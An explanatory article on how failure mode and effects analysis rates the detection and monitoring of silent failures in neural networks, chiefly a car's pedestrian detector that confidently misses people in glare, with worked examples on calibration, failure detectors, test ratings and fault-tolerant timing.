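# Detection ratings for silent failures in neural network components

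## FMEA, its detection rating and what a silent failure is

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding the ways a product can fail before it reaches customers. Engineers list each possible failure and give it three ratings from 1 to 10: how bad its effect would be, how often its cause is likely to arise, and how well the existing tests and checks would find it. The method dates from 1949, Ford introduced it to car manufacturing in the 1970s, and engineers now apply it to products that contain neural networks. The third rating, called the detection rating, is hard to justify for these products because a network can produce a wrong output that looks exactly like a right one.

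Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, produced such a case in a driving simulator. A car with a forward camera turned a corner into low sun, and glare saturated the camera for about a second and a half. A pedestrian stood in plain view before and after the turn. During the glare, the car's neural network, a 2020 object detector named YOLOv4, left the pedestrian out of its output for 12 frames in a row. The braking software therefore received output in the normal format, with no pedestrian and no error code. In two other runs, the network detected the pedestrian but labelled the person with high confidence as something else, such as a statue.

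Something similar happens on real roads. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, that occurred with Tesla's camera-based driver assistance switched on. Tesla had installed a system to detect degraded camera vision. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this system did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that an updated version might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026 but has not ruled that a defect exists.

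### The worksheet and its three ratings

An FMEA is in practice a large table, sometimes with hundreds of rows. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, describes its columns. The function is what the component must do, and the failure mode is the way it fails to do it. In a design FMEA the cause lies one level below the component and the effect one level above. Controls come in two kinds, those that prevent the cause and those that detect the cause or the failure. A row for the camera network might read:

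| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Prevention control | Detection control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every pedestrian within 30 m | Pedestrian missing from the list | Low sun saturates the camera | Car does not brake and hits the pedestrian | Glare images in the training data | Test drives into low sun |

Severity (S) rates the effect of a failure, and a 10 can mean danger to a person without warning. Occurrence (O) rates how likely the cause is, given the prevention controls. Detection (D) rates the detection controls, and a higher number means worse detection. *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019), a set of slides for the car industry, gives the range for ability to detect as "Very Low (10) to Very High (1)". D covers what tests find before release, while a separate monitoring rating (M) covers detection during use.

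Severity (S) can be lowered only by a new design concept in which the failure can no longer cause the effect. Better controls do not lower it. Without such a change, S stays at 9 or 10 for a network whose errors can kill someone, and the team can reduce only the occurrence and detection ratings.

### From risk priority number to action priority

For decades, teams multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number, RPN = S × O × D, which runs from 1 to 1,000. They dealt with the highest numbers first. If the camera row has severity 10, occurrence 3 and detection 10, its RPN is 300. If the team then argues that detection should be 4, the RPN falls to 120 even though the network hasn't changed.

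The RPN's weakness is that it weights severity, occurrence and detection equally. Barsalou compares a failure rated 10, 6 and 2 with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, yet the first threatens life and the second is almost unnoticeable. In its 2008 manual, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, suggested that teams should not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a lookup table. The table gives each of the 1,000 combinations of ratings an action priority of high, medium or low, with most weight on severity and least on detection. If the priority is high, the team must improve something or document a strong reason why the current controls suffice. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, no action is required.

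Detection has the least weight in the table, so a generous D does little harm in most rows. At severity 9 or 10, an occurrence rating of 6 or more gives a high priority whatever the detection rating, and an occurrence rating of 1 gives a low one. At occurrence 4 or 5, only a perfect D of 1 changes the priority. The camera row, however, has occurrence 3, where a D of 7 to 10 gives a high priority, 5 or 6 a medium one, and 1 to 4 a low one. Moving D from 10 to 4 therefore takes the row from "must act" to "need not act". A claim about detection cannot lower the priority of a network that errs often, but it decides the priority of rare, deadly errors, for which engineers have the fewest recorded failures to support the claim.

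Some analysts avoid the problem by leaving out the detection rating. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) carried out an FMEA of networks that read traffic signs, where one common error was reading a 20 limit as a 70. They omitted detection because the system works in real time, and ranked failures by probability times severity. This treats every failure as equally hard to detect, so a working monitor doesn't lower a failure's score.

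### A dead sensor and a well-formed wrong answer

Ordinary hardware failures are often easy to detect. If a wire to a sensor breaks, the signal disappears, and the receiving computer detects that a message is missing. If a sensor with a working range of 0.5 to 4.5 volts outputs 4.9, a one-line range check catches it. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a network that finds lesions in scans. It sorts the causes of a faulty prediction into hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input, and rates the chance that a hardware failure passes unnoticed as minimal.

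None of these checks helps with the missed pedestrian. The output arrives on time for every frame, each box lies inside the image and each score lies between 0 and 1. A silent failure, then, is a wrong output that arrives in the normal format, on time and with no error signal. Some researchers add that the network must be confident. The wider definition is safer, because a low score warns nobody unless some other component acts on it: in another of Yang and Wang's runs a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, the confidence score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, and the rest of the system took no notice. (Car engineers also use the term "fail-silent", which means nearly the opposite. As *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) explains, a fail-silent component stops producing output when it fails.)

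Conventional software can fail silently too. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) gives the example of a flight simulator that models flight conditions imprecisely, which a user without special knowledge cannot notice. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, argues that machine learning brings no new failure modes. It reasons that any fault in the data or training results in an incorrect output for some input, as with most software failures, so the standard's existing advice on failure analysis applies.

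That is right about the failure mode column, but it does not settle the detection column. Programmers can derive checks from a written specification of what a function should return. For a learned component, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, the specification is a set of training examples. Nobody can write down the correct output for every camera image in advance, so engineers have no independent answer to compare the component's output with. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a worksheet for AI that lists an observable signal beside each failure mode. Engineers cannot fill in that entry for a silent failure until they build something that produces a signal.

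### Networks, unfamiliar inputs and failure detectors

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Developers train it with a program that gradually changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. The trained network then computes an output for any input of the right size, even if the input makes no sense.

A network that sorts images into classes first computes one raw score per class, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and usually turns the scores into shares with the softmax function:

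$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If glare in an image of a pedestrian leads a three-class network to give raw scores of 1 for "pedestrian", 0 for "vehicle" and 6 for "empty road", softmax converts them to 0.7%, 0.2% and 99.1%, and the network outputs "empty road". Softmax compares the scores only with one another, so the percentages add up to 100% even for an image that fits no class. They can be mistaken for probabilities of being right. Gao and colleagues note that a high one does not always mean a correct answer, partly because of how training works.

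A neural network's reliability depends heavily on how closely its inputs resemble the training data. Inputs that resemble it are in-distribution, and those that don't, such as an object of an unknown class, are out-of-distribution (OOD). Distribution shift is a broader change between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a veterans' hospital. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises.

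Human intuition is a poor guide to which inputs are hard. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023-model cars toward a mannequin crossing a road in the dark. Reflective strips make a person easier for drivers to see, but when the mannequin wore them, the automatic brakes of the Honda and the Mazda did not slow the car at all. The Mazda had slowed by 30% under low beams when the same mannequin wore plain black. The Subaru stopped in all but one of its trials. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the sensors or the algorithms caused the failures.

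Engineers respond by adding a failure detector, which gives each output or input a suspicion score during use and raises a flag when the score crosses a fixed value, the operating threshold. The simplest detector subtracts the largest softmax share from 1, which gives the image above a suspicion score of only 0.009.

### Counting what a detector catches

Suppose a network produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and engineers try this simple detector at three thresholds. The numbers are invented.

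| Operating threshold | Wrong outputs flagged | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs flagged | Detected fraction | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 30 | 19 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 48 | 2 | 380 | 96% | 40% |

The detected fraction is the share of the 50 wrong outputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 950 correct outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. False alarms affect safety as well as comfort, since a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway creates a new hazard. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detected errors. At the middle threshold, only 40 of the detector's 135 flags mark a real error.

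Here a "positive" is an output that the detector flags, whatever the network's answer was. A false negative is a wrong output that the detector did not flag. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses "silent failure" only for these cases.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detected fraction against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Straight lines through the three points above give an AUROC of about 0.90. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it isn't enough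 to assign a detection rating, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can miss 30 errors at one threshold and 2 at another.

The detected fraction leaves out how often the network errs. A better network that makes 20 errors per 1,000, with a poor detector that catches half of them, leaves 10 silent failures, as many as in the middle row. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) therefore argues for scoring the network and its detector together, by the number of silent failures that remain.

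In Yang and Wang's simulation, a monitor checked that a pedestrian within 30 metres kept a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The network broke this requirement 31 times in 100 difficult runs, and the monitor flagged 29 of those failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, though Yang and Wang calculate that the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The same statistical method puts the actual detection rate between roughly 79% and 99%. They also used the monitor's own requirement to identify failures, which favours the monitor. The two missed failures were pedestrians given a confident wrong label, an error for which they had written no rule.

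A careful FMEA team could use that result to justify a much better detection rating or almost no change. The camera network is rated 10 when it has no effective control, so which controls justify a better rating, and how much better should it be?

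## Why wrong outputs look like right ones

The easiest detection control to add would use the network's confidence, meaning its largest softmax value, because every classification already comes with one. Many wrong outputs don't have low confidence, partly because of the softmax formula, so a confidence threshold would miss them.

Suppose a network gives three classes raw scores of 8, 2 and 1. Softmax converts them to a confidence of 0.997 for the first class. Now double all three scores. The confidence rises above 0.99999, although doubling adds no new evidence about the image. This happens because the ratio between two shares depends only on the difference between their scores:

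$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{z_1 - z_2}$$

A gap of 6 means odds of about 400 to 1, and a gap of 12 about 160,000 to 1. Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 1, −5 and −6 also give 0.997, even though every score is much lower than before. Developers can add the missing "none of these" class, but they then need training examples of everything the network might encounter that isn't a pedestrian, a vehicle or an empty road.

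### Confidence far from the training data

Unfamiliar inputs can produce this kind of inflated score. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of these networks approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any fixed direction.

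The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, within each of which every raw score is a linear function of the input. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. Each score then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing, and softmax turns that gap into near-certainty. The argument fails if two classes have identical slopes in that region, which hardly ever happens in a normally trained network.

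Pixel values have limits, so no real image lies infinitely far away and the theorem doesn't directly apply to cameras. Hein and colleagues therefore tested whether the same effect occurs in images. They multiplied random noise by a constant until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the result back into the valid pixel range. On each of four standard datasets, the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these meaningless images. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles also averaged 80% confidence on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images.

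### How training raises confidence

Networks can also be too confident on familiar inputs. Developers usually train a classifier to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the share that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at a share of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99, and it never reaches zero. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the confidence. The network then remains this confident on new images, which it misclassifies far more often.

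Developers have little reason to stop training earlier. In one network that Guo and colleagues followed, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Larger networks and those trained with weaker penalties on large weights were more overconfident, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown why. Size does not fully explain the overconfidence, according to later theoretical work cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026).

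### Calibration and temperature scaling

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the outputs with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ outputs into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs:

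$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, so the ECE tends to understate the problem.

The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax step. Developers choose $T$ to fit labelled images that they kept out of training. With $T = 2$, the scores 8, 2 and 1 become 4, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.997 to 0.93. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes.

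Temperature scaling does much less for failure detection than for calibration. It divides all of the network's scores by the same number, so the highest score stays highest and the network gives the same answers, with the same errors. With two classes, scaling also never changes which of two outputs has the higher confidence. Any threshold on the new scale therefore flags the same outputs as some threshold on the old one, and the AUROC stays the same. With more classes the order can change, but the method isn't designed to rank wrong outputs below correct ones.

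### Confident errors from a calibrated network

A perfectly calibrated network can still make confident errors, because calibration describes an average over many outputs. If a network assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each of 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated on those outputs, but a check that flags confidence below 0.95 misses all 100 errors.

The errors may also cluster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9,800 of the frames show ordinary daylight and contain 50 errors, while the other 200 face a low sun and contain the other 50. The error rate is about 0.5% in daylight and 25% in glare, but the confidence is 0.99 in both. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A classifier assigns a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of the group do have cancer, but the rate is 100% in one subgroup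 and 20% in another. They call the resulting inaccuracy in the probabilities the grouping loss, and they measured it in image and language networks, especially on data that differed from the training data.

A network that is right 95% of the time and always outputs a confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. A low ECE therefore doesn't justify a better detection rating. An FMEA team needs the fraction of wrong outputs detected at the operating threshold, which calibration doesn't measure.

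### How well current models are calibrated

The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found is no longer universal among image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older and newer designs on ImageNet, a benchmark of web photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer designs were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt, for instance, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. On medical images, the type of architecture mattered more than its age. Recalibration helped less on three of the four medical datasets and could do harm when the images changed strongly.

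Networks that locate objects can be much worse calibrated. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the detector DETR had an expected calibration error of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night, while smaller and simpler detectors had more consistent scores.

Language models can state their confidence in words, but most studies still find it too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on how well they could judge the probability that their answers were right. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. This makes their stated confidence less useful to a monitor, because errors are most common on hard questions.

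Results also vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. The best two models reached 0.103, about as good as a human tester, but five did worse than the guesser, including one of the newest models, which had the worst score at 0.367.

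Models from the second half of 2026 still have this problem on difficult work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models questions about a folder of financial documents. When irrelevant files surrounded the evidence, the models were right 67.5% to 80.5% of the time, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities were far too high, but it tended to give higher ones to the problems it went on to solve. For a failure detector, this ordering matters more than accurate probabilities, because engineers can adjust a threshold to suit a badly calibrated score,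 but no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones if both get the same score.

### Wrong labels and misleading backgrounds

Some errors come from the data, and the network's confidence can't reveal them. If the people who labelled the training images missed a pedestrian, training treats that pedestrian as background and pushes the network to miss similar ones. Such omissions are common. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that, in samples of 600 images from each of three widely used datasets, the original labels missed 13.1% of the objects in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI, a driving dataset. The test labels have the same gaps, so a network that repeats the omission isn't penalised for it. Developers also use such labels to choose the temperature, so the errors carry over into the calibration.

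A network can also learn a feature that merely tends to accompany the class. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on pavements, the network treats pavement as part of the evidence for a pedestrian. This works on test images from the same source, so both accuracy and calibration look good.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured how background affects object detection by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Five detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects than in the originals, while their false detections fell. Because pasting might create artefacts, the study also sorted unaltered photographs by how often each kind of object appears in that kind of scene. In the least typical scenes, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects than in neutral ones.

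### Missed objects leave no score

An object detector first generates many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. It then discards those below a threshold and merges boxes that overlap. A pedestrian who never gets a candidate box has no score, so a monitor that reads scores cannot flag the miss.

Zlotnikov and colleagues found that this happened often. On the least compatible backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. A monitor that tracked average confidence would have shown little change. Lowering the threshold recovered only some of the missing objects.

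Other detectors miss objects for different reasons. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) describes a network that finds drones with a motion-sensitive camera and breaks down its 15,215 misses. In 67.6% of them, a candidate existed but scored below the threshold, and in 2.0% no candidate overlapped the drone. Most of the rest were misplaced boxes or boxes that the merging step removed. A confidence monitor that also read the discarded candidates might catch many misses in this network but few in the ones that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested. An FMEA team therefore has to sort its own detector's misses in this way before it can credit such a monitor.

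A detector's calibration error doesn't reveal missed objects either. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) defines it using only the boxes that the detector outputs. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians is still perfectly calibrated if it gives every box a confidence of 0.9 and 90% of the boxes are correct.

### Why ordinary diagnostics raise no alarm

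Safety-related software already contains many diagnostics, but they don't necessarily work as detection controls for the network. The table shows how three common ones respond when the camera network misses the pedestrian in the glare.

| Diagnostic | How it works | What it catches | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Compares a value with fixed limits | Impossible values | Passes: every box lies inside the image |
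| Watchdog | Restarts a program that fails to reset a timer | Crashes and endless loops | Passes: the network finishes on time |
| Checksum | Recomputes a number from stored or transmitted data and compares it with the original | Damaged memory and messages | Passes: the data are intact |

A checksum can confirm that the network's weights are exactly those that training produced, but it cannot detect a fault that was already in them. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, likewise distinguish predicting a model's wrong outputs from the task of conventional monitors, which use rules to detect hardware errors and crashes.

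Standard FMEA vocabulary obscures the difference between a wrong output and a late or missing one. The AIAG and VDA handbook suggests seven ways a function can fail, including "no function", "intermittent function" and "delayed function", but none of them is simply a wrong answer. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) classifies an incorrect value as "partial function". It also compares the handbook's list with an older classification for computing systems that separates wrong content from wrong timing and from halts. Listing these failures separately in a worksheet makes it harder to credit a watchdog, which covers timing and halts, with detecting wrong content.

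A diagnostic that checks whether an output's content is correct needs the correct answer, which engineers usually have only in testing. *LFA* (2026), which trains a monitor for missed objects, matches the detector's boxes with boxes that people drew beforehand and counts every unmatched object as a miss. If a checker could always locate the pedestrians on the road, the network would be unnecessary. Sometimes the correct answer becomes available later, as when glare fades and the pedestrian reappears, but the car may have needed to brake before then. A monitor that has to act in time must use indirect evidence, such as the low probability that a person who was in plain view a moment ago has vanished.

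## Detection before release and detection during use

A monitor that flags when a pedestrian disappears from the network's output runs while a customer is driving, so it belongs under the monitoring rating (M), not the detection rating (D). A team that merges the two ratings can give a network a good detection rating without testing it properly.

### The detection scale

If several tests address the same failure, the team records the D of the best one. The table condenses the scale in the AIAG and VDA handbook, as taught in Omnex's training course *AIAG VDA DFMEA for Practitioners* (2019). Row 7 uses the corrected wording from the handbook's official errata sheet, as given in the Japanese Standards Association's bilingual copy, *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020).

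| D | Test method |
|---|---|
| 10 | None defined yet |
| 9 | General test, not designed to find this failure or its cause |
| 8 | New and unproven |
| 7 | New and unproven, but early enough to change production tools |
| 5–6 | Proven, but so late that a failed test may delay production |
| 2–4 | Proven, and early enough to change production tools |
| 1 | Proven always to find the failure, or earlier tests showed that it cannot occur |

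The rating of a proven, early test depends on its type. A pass-fail test, which compares a result with a limit, gets a 4. A test that raises the load until the part fails gets a 3, and one that tracks how performance declines gets a 2.

The scale gives a better rating to a mature test run at the right time, but it doesn't account for the share of failures that the test finds. The detection control in the camera row was "test drives into low sun". If the team calls these drives a proven pass-fail method and runs them early, D is 4 and the row's action priority drops from high to low. If the method is new and unproven, D is 7 or 8 and the priority stays high. The team could justify calling the method proven by, for example, checking that the test drives expose the weakness in an older network known to miss pedestrians in glare.

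Test results can also lower the occurrence rating, as a note in the errata sheet confirms. The same drives may therefore improve both the occurrence and detection ratings, but each needs its own evidence. Lowering D requires a test that would have failed a bad network. Lowering the occurrence rating requires that the network passed, but passing a weak test does not justify lowering either rating.

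### What tests of a network can and cannot find

In testing, engineers know the correct answer because they placed the mannequin in the road or labelled the pedestrians in the recording, so they can count how many the network misses. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so an error found once is easy to reproduce. Engineers can also test to failure by increasing the glare in a simulator until the network stops detecting the pedestrian. They can then measure the margin between the glare the network tolerates and the glare of a normal winter afternoon.

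Degradation testing transfers less well to neural networks. Engineers can measure the wear on a seal or a bearing and predict when it will fail. A network's weights don't wear, but its error rate changes when the roads, the weather or the camera change, and an endurance test on the finished network can't predict that.

Tests also can't cover every input. A car camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, more than a test set of 100,000 images contains. Successive frames are similar, so the comparison slightly overstates the gap, but a fleet of cars still meets far more situations than any test programme does.

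Testing a neural network at the extremes doesn't show that it will work in between. A network that detects a pedestrian with the sun 5 and 15 degrees above the horizon may still miss the same person at 10 degrees. For a simple mechanical part, engineers can often rely on tests at the extremes. If a bracket holds at −40 °C and at 85 °C, it will probably hold at 20 °C.

The hardest cases to find are those that nobody thought to test. VDA (2025), which covers risk analysis for software, warns that an FMEA reflects only the systems and functions known when the team carries it out, so it leaves out unspecified or unmodelled states. If nobody lists low sun as a cause, the worksheet has no row for it and no D rating.

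Suppose the test drives reveal the weakness in glare, and developers add glare images and retrain the network. Nearly every weight may change, so the new network can make errors that the old one did not. The team therefore has to repeat its other tests as well before it can keep the detection ratings based on them.

For these reasons, the team cannot justify a D of 1 for the camera network. It can justify a rating between 2 and 4 for a specific, well-understood cause such as low sun, if it has shown that its test exposes that cause. A rating of 7 or worse is more realistic for a row whose cause is "unfamiliar object", because the test set can contain only objects that someone thought of.

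### FMEA-MSR and the monitoring scale

The 2019 handbook added a separate analysis, the supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR), for failures during use. It keeps the severity rating but replaces occurrence with a frequency rating (F) and detection with a monitoring rating (M). *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* (Chiyedu Rajasimha, Arjun and Gowdra Chandrashekhar, 2022) applies the method to a system whose built-in safety mechanisms check it while the car is moving.

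M covers both monitoring and system response, so a monitor that flags the failure does not improve the rating if the car does not respond. The next table condenses a draft scale from VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a set of slides from the year before the handbook appeared.

| M | Detection and response during use |
|---|---|
| 10 | None, or too late |
| 9 | Almost never |
| 8 | In very few relevant operating conditions |
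| 7 | Low probability, by the system or the driver |
| 6, 5, 4 | In many, very many or most operating conditions, by the system or the driver |
| 3 | Automatic, with high probability |
| 2 | Automatic and certain in all relevant operating conditions |
| 1 | Automatic and certain in any operating condition |

The cause listed in each worksheet row determines which operating conditions are relevant to its detection rating. A monitor that stops working in low sun deserves a 9 or a 10 in the row where low sun is the cause, even if it works on most roads and in most weather and so might seem to deserve a 4.

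Other scales are more generous. Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* gives a 3 to a continuous automatic monitor that "possibly" detects the failure. A monitor that flags 40% of wrong outputs would qualify for that rating, because the better ratings on the scale depend largely on how often a check runs and how automated it is.

Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* advises that a design with no monitoring or response components does not need an FMEA-MSR. That is sensible for a bracket, but a team could use the same advice to skip the analysis for an unmonitored camera network. According to the errata sheet, a failure with no monitoring control should get a monitoring rating (M) of 10. If the network's errors can kill someone, the team should do the analysis and record that rating.

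Very good monitoring can also change the severity used to set the action priority. According to the software company Ansys, when M is 1, the handbook uses the severity of the mitigated effect, such as a car slowing down and warning the driver instead of hitting a pedestrian. M can be 1 only if the monitoring is certain to detect the failure in any condition. No failure detector for a network has achieved this, so the camera row keeps its severity of 10.

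### Why a runtime monitor should not lower D

A monitor in the customer's car cannot reveal a weakness before that car is on the road. A team that lowers D because of the monitor makes the tests look good on the worksheet, which removes the pressure to improve them. The team also counts the monitor twice, once in D and again in M.

Engineers can run the monitor during test drives and examine every frame it flags, which may lead them to errors they would otherwise have overlooked. In that case the monitor is part of a test method, and the team can include it in D on the same terms as any other test. The rating then depends on the weaknesses the monitor exposed before release, not on what it might flag afterwards. The monitor is also a component that can fail, so it needs its own rows and its own tests.

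Outside the car industry, a single rating often has to cover both stages. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* multiplies occurrence, severity and detection, and has no separate monitoring rating (M). In one of its failure modes, the network misses a tumour lesion and nobody with specialist experience reviews the images before treatment. Such a review happens during use, so in a car worksheet it would affect M. Teams with only one rating should at least write down which stage each control belongs to.

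### The fault-tolerant time interval

Monitoring and response during use must occur within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If they do not, the errata sheet sets M at 10, the same rating as for no monitoring.

The first printing of the handbook used a different term, the fault handling time interval, and defined it as the maximum time before the hazardous event. The correction to "minimum" makes the rule much stricter, because the team has to plan for a missed pedestrian who is close to the car, even though one 100 metres away would leave it plenty of time.

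Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when its network misses a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. With hard braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 12 metres to stop:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 12 \text{ m}$$

That leaves 18 metres, which the car covers in 1.3 seconds, after which it can no longer stop in time. The glare in Yang and Wang's simulation lasted slightly longer than 1.3 seconds. A monitor that recognised the error only when the pedestrian reappeared could therefore have a detected fraction of 100% and still warrant an M of 10, because it would flag each failure too late for the car to stop.

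Many monitors reduce false alarms by judging several frames together. If one needs 20 frames at 30 frames a second, it can't raise a flag until 0.7 of the 1.3 seconds have passed, and the brakes also need time to build pressure. Texas Instruments (2022) lists the fault-tolerant time interval among the constraints that determine how often a diagnostic must run. A self-test at every engine start may be enough for a fault that develops over weeks, but it would not detect this one in time.

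### Diagnostic coverage and its levels

The handbook refers engineers to Annex D of ISO 26262-5, the hardware part of the road-vehicle safety standard, for judging how effective monitoring is. The annex concerns diagnostic coverage, the share of an element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)*, a Chinese guide to the standard, gives the annex's three coverage levels as 60% (low), 90% (medium) and 99% (high).

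ISO (2018) uses coverage to estimate how many dangerous failures remain. If $\lambda$ is the element's failure rate and $K$ its coverage in percent, the estimated rate of failures that escape is

$$\lambda_{\text{RF}} = \lambda \left(1 - \frac{K}{100}\right)$$

If a part fails 100 times in a billion hours, 40 of those failures go undetected at low coverage (60%), 10 at medium (90%) and 1 at high (99%). High coverage therefore detects nine in ten of the failures that medium coverage misses.

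ISO developed this measure for random hardware faults. Infineon, a chip maker, gives the example of alpha particles and neutrons that strike a chip and cause a temporary error, which rewriting the value can remove. ISO's equations assume that failures are independent and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a failure in the next hour is always the same. A network's errors, however, are systematic. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes systematic failures as deterministic and notes that basic redundancy does not prevent them. If a network misses a pedestrian, it will miss the same pedestrian when run again on the same frame, and so will a second copy running beside it.

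### Should engineers borrow the measure for networks?

The best argument for borrowing diagnostic coverage is that driving conditions can make the timing of errors random. The network always makes the same error on the same image, but nobody can predict when a car will encounter that image. Over millions of kilometres, errors occur irregularly, and the team needs to know what share of them the monitor catches. If 1,000 dangerous errors occur and the monitor handles 900, 100 remain, whatever caused them. Safety engineers also already know the measure, and the handbook directs them to it.

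The subtraction is sound, but the formula needs a failure rate. Engineers can estimate one for hardware from tests and field data. For software, VDA says that no reliable failure probabilities are available, so a quantitative risk estimate is impossible in most cases. A coverage of 90% means little if we don't know whether the network makes ten or ten thousand dangerous errors a year.

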